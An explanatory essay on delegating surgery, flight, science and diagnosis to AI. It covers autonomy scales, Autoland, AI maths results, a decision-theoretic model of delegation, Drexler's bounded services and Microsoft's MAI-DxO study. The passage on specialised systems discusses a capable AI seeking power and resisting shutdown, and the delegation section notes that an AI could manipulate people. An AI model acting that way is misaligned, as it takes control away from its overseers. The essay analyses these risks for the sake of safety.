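# Delegating engineering, science and medicine to AI, and how much understanding the machine and its overseers need

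## What is being delegated, and whose understanding is in question

To delegate work to artificial intelligence (AI) is to let an AI system carry out a task and to act on the result without redoing the work. Engineers, scientists and doctors now do this, or consider doing it, with work that takes people years to learn. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, describe a robot that performed a stage of gallbladder removal on eight gallbladders outside the body, with no surgeon guiding its arms. Autoland, an emergency system from the avionics company Garmin, takes control of a small aircraft and lands it when the pilot cannot. It can start on its own, or anyone aboard can start it by pressing a button, and more than 2,500 aircraft carry it, as Daleo (2026) reported in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*. (In the one emergency on record, in December 2025, both pilots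 were conscious and chose to watch the system land, according to Daleo's earlier article, *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*.)

Each case raises the question of how much the machine and the people using it need to understand. Does the robot have to know what a gallbladder does, or why a cut in the wrong duct harms a patient, or is it enough that the clips and cuts go in the right places? The passenger who presses the button may know nothing about flying, and the plane will land just as well. It is much less clear whether a surgeon could know as little about the operation that the robot performs.

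How much a machine understands does not by itself settle how much its overseers need to understand, though people often treat the two questions as one. A machine that understands nothing may still be safe without an expert standing beside it, if its makers have tested it thoroughly and confined it to conditions they know. Impressive results do not by themselves show that experts can stop learning the field, because even a machine that understands its task very well may need people who can tell whether it is doing what they wanted.

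"The people relying on it" also covers several groups: the passenger, the engineers who designed Autoland, and the officials of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, who certified it in 2020. The passenger doesn't need to understand Autoland because other people did the necessary thinking beforehand. So it matters who must understand the system and when, as well as how much.

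### The main terms

Oversight means the arrangements by which people judge, limit, correct or stop a system that does delegated work. It includes watching the system as it runs, but also certifying it before it is sold, as happened with Autoland, and having people ready to take back control, as the two pilots were. People often oversee a system by setting operating limits, the stated conditions within which it may act alone.

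Domain expertise is the trained knowledge and skill of a field, such as surgery, flying or structural engineering, and it is different from knowledge of the machine. A surgeon who knows the anatomy thoroughly may not know when a surgical robot's cameras are likely to misread it. The engineer who built the vision software may know that but be unable to tell one duct from another.

A specialised system, also called narrow AI, is built for or restricted to one kind of task. A general model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is trained on very broad data so that it can attempt almost any task that people can put in words, images or code. The gallbladder robot shows that the two differ more in training than in design. It uses the same machine-learning architecture as ChatGPT but learned from recordings of surgeons doing this one operation, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery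 Autonomously Through AI Training*. Airliners have carried specialised systems for decades. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems and aviation safety at Stanford, told CNN for *AI is learning to fly airplanes* that cockpit automation today works "within a narrowly defined scope".

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Today it is usually a general model with access to software tools. For example, a model works as an agent when engineers let it run the load calculations for a bridge, change the design and run them again until the bridge meets the specification, but not when it only answers a question about the bridge. People delegate more to an agent than they do when they ask for a single answer, because they also hand over the intermediate choices and may never look at most of them.

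### A working meaning of "understanding"

Whether a machine can really understand anything is an old philosophical dispute, and much of it concerns inner experience, which no test of a surgical robot will reveal. Delegation calls for a meaning that people can test. On such a meaning, someone or something understands a task to the extent that it can do the following:

- explain a result, giving reasons that others can hold against the facts;
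- predict what would change if the conditions changed, before anyone tries it;
- cope with a case outside its training.

A surgeon who understands gallbladder removal can explain why one duct is safe to clip and the one beside it is not, predict how scarring from an earlier infection would change the operation, and manage when the anatomy matches no textbook. The same tests apply to machines and to the people who oversee them.

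A person can have some of these abilities and lack others. Many pilots handle a gusty crosswind well but explain poorly what their hands are doing, while an aerodynamicist may explain it well but be unable to land. Understanding in this sense is therefore a matter of degree, and it is always understanding of a particular subject. In the dispute about machines, general understanding means the ability to grasp why things happen across many subjects, and so to act sensibly in a situation nobody prepared for.

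The tests also differ in how much they prove. A general model has learned from a vast number of written explanations, so it can produce a fluent one whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Predictions and answers to unfamiliar cases are harder to fake, because they can be checked against what actually happens.

Axel Krieger, who works on the gallbladder robot at Johns Hopkins University, said in the university's release, reprinted by Neuroscience News, that the work moves the field towards robots that "truly understand surgical procedures". The experiment tested part of the working meaning of understanding. The researchers changed the robot's starting position and dyed the tissue to alter its appearance, and the robot still finished. This is a modest pass on unfamiliar cases, because the operation stayed the same and the tissue neither bled nor moved with a patient's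 breathing. Kim and colleagues describe how the robot's planning software puts its next step into words, but an instruction to move an arm doesn't explain why the robot should move it. The release mentions no test of whether the robot could predict the effect of a change. It would be fair to say that the robot adapts, but "understands" is too strong a word for what the team showed.

### What people can do, what they can check, and what they can do neither with

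How much the people need to understand depends partly on the task. People can do some tasks themselves, but slowly or only with scarce skilled labour. One example is labelling the recording of an operation, which takes a long time by hand and commonly falls to trainees. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, a 2026 article from King's College London and partner hospitals, mentions a commercial product that annotates a surgical video and emails it to the surgeon five minutes after the case ends. The surgeon can watch the recording and see whether the labels are right. Gallbladder removal is another example, even though the robot was slower than a surgeon, because people can do the whole job and a surgeon at the screen can see whether the robot is doing it properly.

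There are other tasks that people cannot do themselves but whose results they can check. A patient reader, or a computer program that tests each step, can confirm a mathematical proof that no one had been able to find. An AI may propose a shape for a bracket that an engineer had never thought of, but a laboratory can load the bracket until it breaks. The results of such tasks may be called verified findings once people have checked that they are correct by methods their field accepts, whether or not anyone can explain them. An understood finding is a verified finding that people in the field can also explain, defend and contest, and a proof can be verified long before it is understood.

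There are also tasks that people can neither do nor check. Suppose a system compares two plans for a cancer operation and recommends the one with the lower chance of complications ten years on. No surgeon could work out that forecast unaided, and nobody can check it for this patient, who will undergo only one of the two operations. People can check the system's track record over many patients. That record is evidence about the system, and it supports this recommendation only to the extent that this patient resembles the earlier ones.

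Which category a task falls into depends on the person. Landing an aircraft is ordinary work for a pilot, but a passenger who has pressed the Autoland button cannot do it herself or judge how well it is being done until the plane has landed. Tools can also change a task's category. For example, a program that checks proofs lets mathematicians confirm arguments far too long for anyone to read.

### Degrees of autonomy

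A machine's autonomy is the share of a task that it carries out without a person directing it. Surgery has the most explicit scale for this. As *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* recounts, Yang and colleagues proposed six levels, from 0 for no autonomy to 5 for full autonomy. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied a closely related scale, which starts at level 1, to the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared from 2015 to 2023.

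| Level | Who does what | Robots in the count by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The surgeon works by hand | Outside the scale |
| 1: robot assistance | The robot follows the surgeon's hands throughout | 42 |
| 2: task autonomy | The robot performs a pre-programmed action for one part of the job | 4 |
| 3: conditional autonomy | The robot draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out while the surgeon supervises | 3 |
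| 4: high autonomy | The robot performs a whole procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5: full autonomy | The robot operates with no person involved | 0 |

The best-known surgical robot, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, is at level 1 because a surgeon at a console controls every movement of the instruments. A robot's appearance is a poor guide to its level. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. A person at a console was driving its arms, so it is also at level 1. At level 2, the AquaBeam system removes prostate tissue with a robotically controlled water jet once the treatment map is ready.

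Experts do not always agree on the grade, even when they describe much the same division of labour between surgeon and machine. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One, a bone-milling robot for knee and hip surgery, at level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put this kind of bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, removes the tissue once the surgeon has approved the plan.

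An international technical report on medical equipment, as summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, divides autonomy more finely into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the execution. The bone-milling robot generates and executes the plan, while the surgeon selects it, by approving it, and monitors the execution. This is more informative than a 3 or a 4 because it shows where a person could still catch a mistake.

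The same division applies to flight. An ordinary autopilot follows a route or holds an altitude using information the pilot has entered, whereas Autoland finds an airport and flies there by itself, as SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* explains. When the pilot is unconscious, Autoland performs all four functions, even though it is a specialised system with a single job.

A highly autonomous system does not necessarily understand much. Gumbs and colleagues place the cardiac pacemaker at level 5 "in all but name". It senses, decides and acts on the patient for years with no clinician involved, but it could not explain a heartbeat. Conversely, a general model may answer difficult questions about cardiology and have no power to act on any patient. The level of autonomy does not measure danger either. Lee and colleagues caution that risk depends on the procedure, and a level 3 robot that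 harvests hair follicles can do less harm than a level 1 robot near an artery.

### Where things stand, and the main views

In December 2026 the extent of delegation differs sharply between fields. AI solves famous open problems in mathematics. Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, and autonomous surgery on soft tissue has not gone beyond animals and removed organs. Airliners still carry two pilots, and European Union rules require at least two on large commercial aeroplanes. A study sponsored by EASA, the Union's aviation safety agency, could not sufficiently demonstrate that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having two with present cockpits. The agency is nonetheless moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, as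 Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

People disagree about how much further delegation should go. Some think that machines should take on the work that people cannot do, and that a cure or a design is just as valuable if nobody could have produced it without a machine's help.

People disagree about how much the machine must understand. Some think a specialised system is enough if it operates within tight limits and has a long track record. Others think that surgery and aviation will sooner or later produce a case outside any limits set for the system, and that only a system with general understanding can handle it.

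Some argue that people who delegate work to a machine must keep their domain expertise, so that they can recognise bad work and take over. Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, takes a position of this kind in CNN's report, insisting on two well-trained pilots on every airline flight. Others maintain that thorough testing and independent checks can replace expertise at the moment of use. A supervising expert may also add less safety than people assume, for two reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should make them doubt it. The other is deskilling, in which people lose a skill, or never acquire it, because a machine does the task.

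## The case for giving machines the work that people cannot do

The argument for delegating this kind of work has four premises:

1. Some results worth having are beyond human ability, or would take people too long to reach.
2. Machines can produce some of those results.
3. Waiting for people to produce them costs lives.
4. People already rely on many things that they cannot explain, and often they are right to.

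If all four premises hold, people should let machines do the work and use the results, even when nobody could have produced them or can say why they are correct. Mathematics now provides strong evidence for the first two. It is less clear how far that success carries over to medicine, where delay kills people.

### Results that people had not reached

Mathematical problems that experts have failed to solve for decades are among the clearest examples of work that people cannot do, or cannot do soon. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most in any earlier year was four. Counterexamples, which a computer can search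 for by brute force, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Many of the solutions came in one batch on October 6, when OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing problems. The company had posed about 4,000, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so the agents solved about one in eleven. The average solution took computing power equal to about three hours of reasoning by the company's public models. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) cites another ranking, on which the batch included 90 of the top 500 open problems. OpenAI has not said which problems the agents failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell what kind of mathematics they still cannot do. Only 127 of the solutions came with code that guarantees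 their logical consistency, and OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts that had no such code.

In engineering, search programs have found designs that perform well although their makers cannot readily say why. *Deep-Learning Enabled Generalized Inverse Design* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to design the tiny metal structures that shape signals on a wireless chip. Human designers usually start from a standard template and adjust its dimensions. The Princeton-led team instead trained a neural network to predict how a structure of almost any shape would behave, and used it to search for a shape with the behaviour they wanted. The search takes minutes, and the resulting shapes look almost random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said in the university's announcement that people cannot really understand these shapes, but that the shapes can work better.

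In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) ran a similar search over arrangements of lasers and mirrors. In simulation, the best arrangements would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of space that the best human design would, and so see nearly four times as far. The physicists then studied the best arrangements and found new physical ideas in them.

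In both cases people knew the underlying physics and could calculate how a design would perform, but they didn't know why this shape or arrangement did better than others. Under the working definition of understanding, they could predict but not explain, though some of the explanation for the detectors came later. An engineer who can simulate a strange design, build it and measure it takes a much smaller risk than a doctor who gives a patient a drug that nobody can explain, because simulations of the human body are far less reliable.

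### Amodei's argument from biology

Dario Amodei made the best-known case for AI in medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He imagines a general model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on a task for weeks. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and give instructions to people. Amodei sets aside when such a system will arrive and asks what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards.

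Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that would do nearly everything biologists do. It would choose experiments and either run them with robots or tell people which ones to run, much as a senior scientist directs graduate students. It would also invent new ways to measure and alter living things. He therefore rejects biologists' frequent objection that AI can analyse data but cannot produce more of it or make it better.

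The argument depends mostly on those inventions. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a technique such as gene editing or genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He believes more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent. His evidence is that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many could have been made much earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The successful projects were often small and nobody expected much from them, so money does not seem to have been the main constraint. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many copies of the machine could pursue them at once.

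Amodei concludes from this that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10. He says this might include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and extending the human lifespan to 150 years. He makes the same estimate for neuroscience, where he expects cures for most mental illness. Some would come from new drugs and finer tools for recording and stimulating neurons. He also expects help from research on artificial neural networks, which scientists can examine far more easily than a brain.

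Amodei does not think that intelligence removes every obstacle. An air force that is short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots, and he argues that extra intelligence is just as useless when something else is scarce. In biology he expects four things to limit it:

- **The speed of experiments.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, trials in people can take years, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
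- **Missing data.** Biologists have a great deal of data, but little of it separates one cause from the thousands of others at work.
- **The complexity of living systems.** It is hard to isolate one part of human metabolism, and harder to change it with predictable effects.
- **Human institutions.** Laws, trial procedures and people's habits slow down the use even of things that work.

Because of the first limit, he is very sceptical that any machine could fit a century of progress into one year. He expects some of the limits to loosen over time, for instance if AI develops cell models good enough to replace animal experiments.

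Amodei himself says the tenfold figure is a guess, and the history he bases it on has other explanations. A scientist may make several great discoveries because the first one brought a laboratory and funding. The years lost before gene editing are obvious only in hindsight. He also says discoveries often came late because other scientists would not support promising work, and cleverer researchers would not necessarily have changed that.

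His argument also requires less blind reliance than the four premises would allow. He values the new techniques because they help people understand living things as well as control them. He thinks Alzheimer's disease may be preventable by fairly simple means "once we actually understand what is going on".

Early versions of the virtual scientist exist. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute that wrote four papers with varying amounts of human help. Conference reviewers, who did not know the author was a machine, accepted three. However, Carl does research on AI, and its experiments run on computers and don't involve waiting for cells to grow.

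### Whether ideas are what science lacks

The main objection to this case is that science is not short of ideas. The number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress by any available measure held steady or slowed, according to *Could AI slow science?* in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. The newsletter compares using AI to produce more research to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. On this view, progress comes from breakthroughs in understanding, such as the discovery that continents move, and publishing many more results may make those breakthroughs harder to achieve.

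Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same slowdown. It cites an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that the growth of the US research workforce lowered researchers' average ability by 37% to 53%, because the most able people had already gone into research. If that is why progress slowed, science is short of able researchers, and AI would relieve the shortage because every copy of a good system is equally able.

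Both views can be partly right, because the bottleneck can change. If AI speeds up the reading, planning and analysis in a laboratory but each experiment takes as long as before, the laboratory will produce hypotheses faster than it can test them.

Extra hypotheses would be useful even if the backlog of untested ones grew, because scientists could pick the most promising from a longer list and learn more from the same number of experiments. But the gain would be less than proportional to the number of new ideas.

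Industry has so far seen little help from AI with the testing itself. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* (2026) reports a spring survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences group. In the survey, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, but only 13% saw it in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in the wet lab, where people handle cells and chemicals. That may change, as the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks now lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language, get a price from an AI agent and have automated equipment run it.

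In computer security, too, important discoveries have increased, but more slowly than discoveries overall. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that databases of known software flaws were growing considerably faster than databases of flaws that attackers had exploited. Discovery also tended to accelerate less for the more severe categories of flaw, although it did accelerate.

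Even in mathematics, which needs no laboratory experiments, the number of solved problems may be a poor measure of progress. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, describes a future in which AI is robustly superhuman at mathematics and progress stalls anyway, though he says this is not a prediction. A group of winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, warned in an open letter that AI companies, by treating open problems as a benchmark, could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding, Hindustan Times reports.

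The objection therefore lowers the speed-up we should expect, more in medicine than in mathematics, but it does not show that the speed-up would be small. Amodei's virtual biologist would design better tests as well as propose more hypotheses, and if it succeeded, the backlog would shrink. The evidence so far comes from systems that mostly help with reading, writing and analysis, so we can infer little from it about whether a machine could shrink the backlog in this way.

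### What delay costs, and what people already accept

About 150,000 people die in the world every day. If a treatment could prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, getting it to everyone who needed it a day sooner would save about 1,500 lives. This is a powerful reason to hurry, but only where the treatment is delayed by work that a machine could do. Many people die of treatable diseases because they cannot pay for treatment.

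COVID-19 vaccines show how much of the delay can come from steps other than design. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would arguably have been enough. A faster designer would not have saved those seven months. Amodei replies that trials are usually slow because most new drugs barely work, and researchers need a very large study to detect a small benefit. Statistics support this, since a trial generally needs about four times as many patients to detect an effect half as large. Much better drugs would therefore need smaller trials, though finding a rare side effect would still take many patients.

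Hurrying may also lead to deaths. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei starts his account of the dangers of AI from the same system that he expects to cure diseases, and he says that AI at this level raises concerns for civilisation as a whole. Anyone deciding how fast to proceed has to weigh the deaths that delay would cause against the chance of an irreversible disaster.

Doctors used anaesthesia and lithium before anyone could explain how they worked. These are better precedents for relying on a machine's unexplained work than the pills and aircraft that most people use without understanding, because a pharmacologist or an engineer can usually explain those. Using anaesthesia and lithium was sensible because doctors could see what happened to patients, and over time those observations became a track record. A new drug designed by a machine has no such record at first. The precedents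 show that people can do without an explanation when they have other good evidence, but not how good that evidence must be.

### When delegating has the higher expected value

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) use decision theory to ask when it is rational to hand a decision to an agent whose aims differ somewhat from one's own. People do this when they use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. In their model, the answer depends on the agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its alignment (how closely its aims match those of the person delegating) and its reach (which options and problems are open to it). The person delegating is unsure of all three. Judging by her own standards, she compares the outcome she expects from delegating with the one she expects from deciding for herself.

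One of their examples is a game in which Alice can open a box or leave it shut. The box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She receives that amount if she opens it and nothing otherwise. Opening is worth (−5 + 3 + 8) / 3 = 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it.

Bob knows more than Alice because he learns one value that is not in the box before he decides. But his aims may differ from hers. There is an even chance that he gains an extra 4 whenever he opens the box, which makes him too eager, and an even chance that he loses 3, which makes him too cautious. The table shows what he would do in each case, and what he would do if he shared Alice's aims.

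| Value Bob rules out | Average of the two left | Bob with Alice's aims | Eager Bob | Cautious Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves shut |
| 8 | −1 | Leaves shut | Opens | Leaves shut |
| **Alice's expected payoff** | | **2.33** | **2.00** | **1.83** |

If Bob shared her aims, Alice should delegate, because his information would raise her expected payoff from 2 to 2.33. If he is equally likely to be eager or cautious, delegating lowers her expected payoff to 1.92, so she should decide for herself. Herrmann and colleagues score the game differently, counting missed gains as losses, and reach the same conclusion. But delegating would be the better choice if Alice thought there was more than a one-in-five chance that Bob shared her aims exactly, with the remaining probability split evenly between the two biases.

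Reach matters most for work that people cannot do. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same information and the same aims. Alice can open three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the last one shut, so she makes 0.67 per box. Bob can open those three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5, so he makes 1.90 per box. If he kept less than 1.23 per box for himself, Alice would still do better by delegating to him. In the same way, a machine whose aims differ slightly from ours may be worth using if it can find treatments that no person could.

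The example assumes that the extra boxes are good ones. Herrmann and colleagues point out that greater reach can also make things much worse. An AI system may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated ways to manipulate others, and may get into situations that a person would never face.

Being willing to hand over any decision at all takes far more. Suppose that the agent shares Alice's aims. She should delegate every possible decision only if she totally trusts the agent, which means that for any quantity X and any threshold t,

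E[X | the agent's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

where E is Alice's own expectation. If all she learned was that the agent expected a drug to add at least two years to a patient's life, she would have to expect at least two years herself. If the agent's aims may differ from hers, the condition is stricter still. On learning what the agent believes and wants, she would have to come round to its preferences between the options. Hardly anyone could reasonably trust a present system that much. The model therefore supports delegating particular kinds of task and counts against handing over everything.

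The model assumes that both sides have consistent beliefs and always choose what they expect to be best, which Herrmann and colleagues accept is rarely true of people or neural networks. It also needs numbers, which Alice can supply because she knows what the box might hold and how Bob's aims might differ from hers. A hospital that wanted to let a system choose between operations would have to estimate how often the system chooses well and how far its aims differ from what patients want. It could get those estimates only from tests of the system or from people who know surgery well enough to recognise a bad choice.

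## Two views on whether the machine needs general understanding

A hospital can measure how often a system chooses well only for the kinds of case it has tested. One attraction of specialised systems is that if a machine does one job under stated conditions, testers can cover most of the kinds of case it will meet. People who want the machine to have general understanding are concerned about the cases that nobody tested.

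The dispute involves two dangers. One is ordinary error, such as a robot clipping the wrong duct. The other is loss of control, in which a capable system pursues its own aims and resists attempts to stop it. An argument that specialised systems avoid loss of control may not be evidence about how often they make ordinary errors.

### Many bounded services instead of one agent

The engineer Eric Drexler argued for specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Earlier writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had usually imagined a single, perfectly rational mind pursuing its goals. Drexler thought they had borrowed this picture from idealised models of human decision-makers. He looked instead at how engineers make AI systems and what the systems are for, which is to provide services. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as having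 limits on its results, the resources it uses and the time it takes. Translation is one of Drexler's examples. A program could translate better than any person and still do nothing else.

Drexler argues that a set of AI services could come to cover nearly every task, as a general mind would, even though new tasks keep appearing. He reasons that developing an AI system is itself a series of tasks, which AI can take over like any others, so one of the services would be developing new services. No single service would need general intelligence or the power to rewrite itself.

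In a hospital, separate services might read the scans, plan the operation and move the instruments. Engineers could test and replace each one separately, and use one to check another's work. The scheme is weaker when time is short. A laboratory that meets a new problem can wait while someone develops a service for it, but a surgeon whose patient starts bleeding from an artery that no scan showed may have a minute or two. Any service that could help must already exist.

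Drexler warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents or give new power to people who mean harm. He thinks the services model eases the problem of controlling a general agent but does not solve it.

### Why AlphaFold would not seek power

Another argument for specialised systems is that they would have no motive to resist shutdown or seek power. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of money and computing power. A general system that can plan may work this out, and may then do either in pursuit of a harmless goal. But to work it out, the system needs a model of the world that includes itself and the people who could switch it off. The usual example of a system without such a model is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins. That task does not require one, so AlphaFold cannot form the motive,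 however good at the task it becomes.

Advocates of this argument conclude that many such systems, each superhuman at one thing, could provide cures and clean energy without the risk of an uncontrollable machine. They accept that criminals could misuse narrow systems, and that a large collection of connected ones might come to behave like a single agent.

The argument is convincing for AlphaFold and probably for a surgical robot, which needs a model of where its own arms are but not of its chances of being switched off. However, a robot with no motive to seek power can still kill a patient by mistake. The argument also applies only to systems that lack general knowledge, and the most prominent "specialised" system in medicine has it.

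### Suleyman's medical superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, now runs Microsoft AI, so he has a commercial interest in the approach he proposes. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) he asks how anyone could control a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and writes that nobody he has met in any company or government has a reassuring answer. He instead proposes systems that far exceed people in particular domains and have real restrictions on their autonomy, which he calls humanist superintelligence. He expects these systems to pose less severe control problems because each would be "domain specific".

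Suleyman separates containment (hard limits on what a system can do) from alignment (giving it aims that match human interests). He thinks containment has to come first, according to The News International's *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is*. HotNews.ro's *AI ne va crește speranța de viață* reports that he told Reuters specialised models could reach superhuman performance with virtually no existential risk, and gave AlphaFold as an example.

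He most wants such a system in medicine. He expects "medical superintelligence" within a few years, by which he means expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, together with planning and prediction in hospitals. As evidence, he cites Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which he says solved 85% of a set of very hard cases, while human doctors "max out at about 20%".

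### What the diagnosis study tested

The figures come from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in stages. The journal selects cases for their difficulty and teaching value. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A language model with access to the whole case file releases findings only on request. Another language model marks the diagnosis, and counts it as correct if it would have led to largely the same treatment as the actual diagnosis.

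MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the likeliest diseases, one chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the cost and check the quality of the work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, the model ordered a brain scan among other tests and wrongly diagnosed antibiotic poisoning, at a cost of $3,431. The five-doctor version asked early whether the patient had drunk any sanitiser, confirmed it with a blood test and got the diagnosis right for $795.

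The main results, with OpenAI's o3 as the language model, were these:

| Who made the diagnosis | Cases | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, one panel | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors worked under unusual conditions. They had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 were in primary care and four were hospital generalists. In practice they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source, mainly because the answers are online. The doctors spent just under 12 minutes on each case. Suleyman's "max out" is also wrong, since 20% was the doctors' average and the best of them reached 41%.

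The peer-reviewed version, which *Science* published in October 2026, made the comparison fairer by including doctors who could consult reference material. *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that these doctors got 36.1% of cases right, compared with 22.3% for doctors without reference material and 83.2% for MAI-DxO. The researchers also added 325 cases from an emergency department, on which the system scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. The system's lead is smaller than the first figures suggested, but still very large.

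The gatekeeper complicates the result a little because it had access to the correct diagnosis when it invented plausible findings for tests that the published report did not mention. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers agreed that none gave the diagnosis away. But in a transcript that Nori and colleagues printed, the biopsy result that pointed to a rare disease was invented, although the system still had to choose to order the biopsy.

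All of the journal's patients were ill, so the first study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. A hospital would need to know this rate before letting such a system order biopsies.

### How specialised the system is

MAI-DxO runs on general-purpose models. The o3 model that played the five doctors also writes code and answers questions about history. For the *Science* version, the team tried models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and got the best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026).

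The general model supplies most of the accuracy. GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the journal cases, and Microsoft's software added about four percentage points while cutting the cost by about $3,000 a case. The software made almost no difference on the emergency cases. It helped some other models more, raising GPT-5.5 from 72% to nearly 87% on the journal cases and Google's weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to nearly 69%, as Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports.

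Other medical products have the same structure. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the diagnostic system Doctorina uses o3 for its doctor role and versions of GPT-5 for most of its other roles. Adapting a general model to medicine can help a lot. *MDIA* (2026) reports that on a test of professional medical questions, GPT-5.4 alone scored 0.481, OpenAI's version for clinicians scored 0.590, and physicians scored 0.437. MDIA's developers report a score of 0.627 for their own system, which also runs several AI agents together.

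Nori and colleagues attribute the result to the breadth of the underlying model's knowledge. Medicine is too large for one person to master, so doctors divide into generalists and specialists, but a general model has much of the knowledge of both. If they are right, MAI-DxO is poor evidence that a machine can do without general understanding.

MAI-DxO is still specialised in the sense that its makers restrict it to one kind of task. It fits Drexler's model of bounded services fairly well, because he argued that people can limit a system's task without limiting what it knows about the world. A good translator, for example, needs to know a great deal about what people are discussing.

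The argument from AlphaFold does not carry over to MAI-DxO. AlphaFold can only predict molecular structures. MAI-DxO uses a general model that has read about hospitals, computers and AI systems, including what people do when an AI system misbehaves. That model could do many other things, and it keeps to diagnosis because of its instructions and because the surrounding software lets it only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. These limits were very tight in the study, where its output went only to a simulator. They would be looser in a hospital that let it read records and order treatment. Suleyman's claim that such systems are easier to control therefore depends on how well their makers build and maintain the restrictions.

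Running many services on a few general models also weakens the checks between them, because a fault in a general model may appear in every service that uses it. In MAI-DxO, the same model plays both the doctor who proposes the leading diagnosis and the doctor who argues against it. The hand sanitiser case shows that this internal argument can help, but it is not an independent second opinion.

Infobae reports that Microsoft is training a model specifically for health with the Mayo Clinic and plans to release it in 2027. If that model diagnosed equally well with much less knowledge of other subjects, it would be better evidence for Suleyman's plan than MAI-DxO is.

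### Trusting a system because it is reliable

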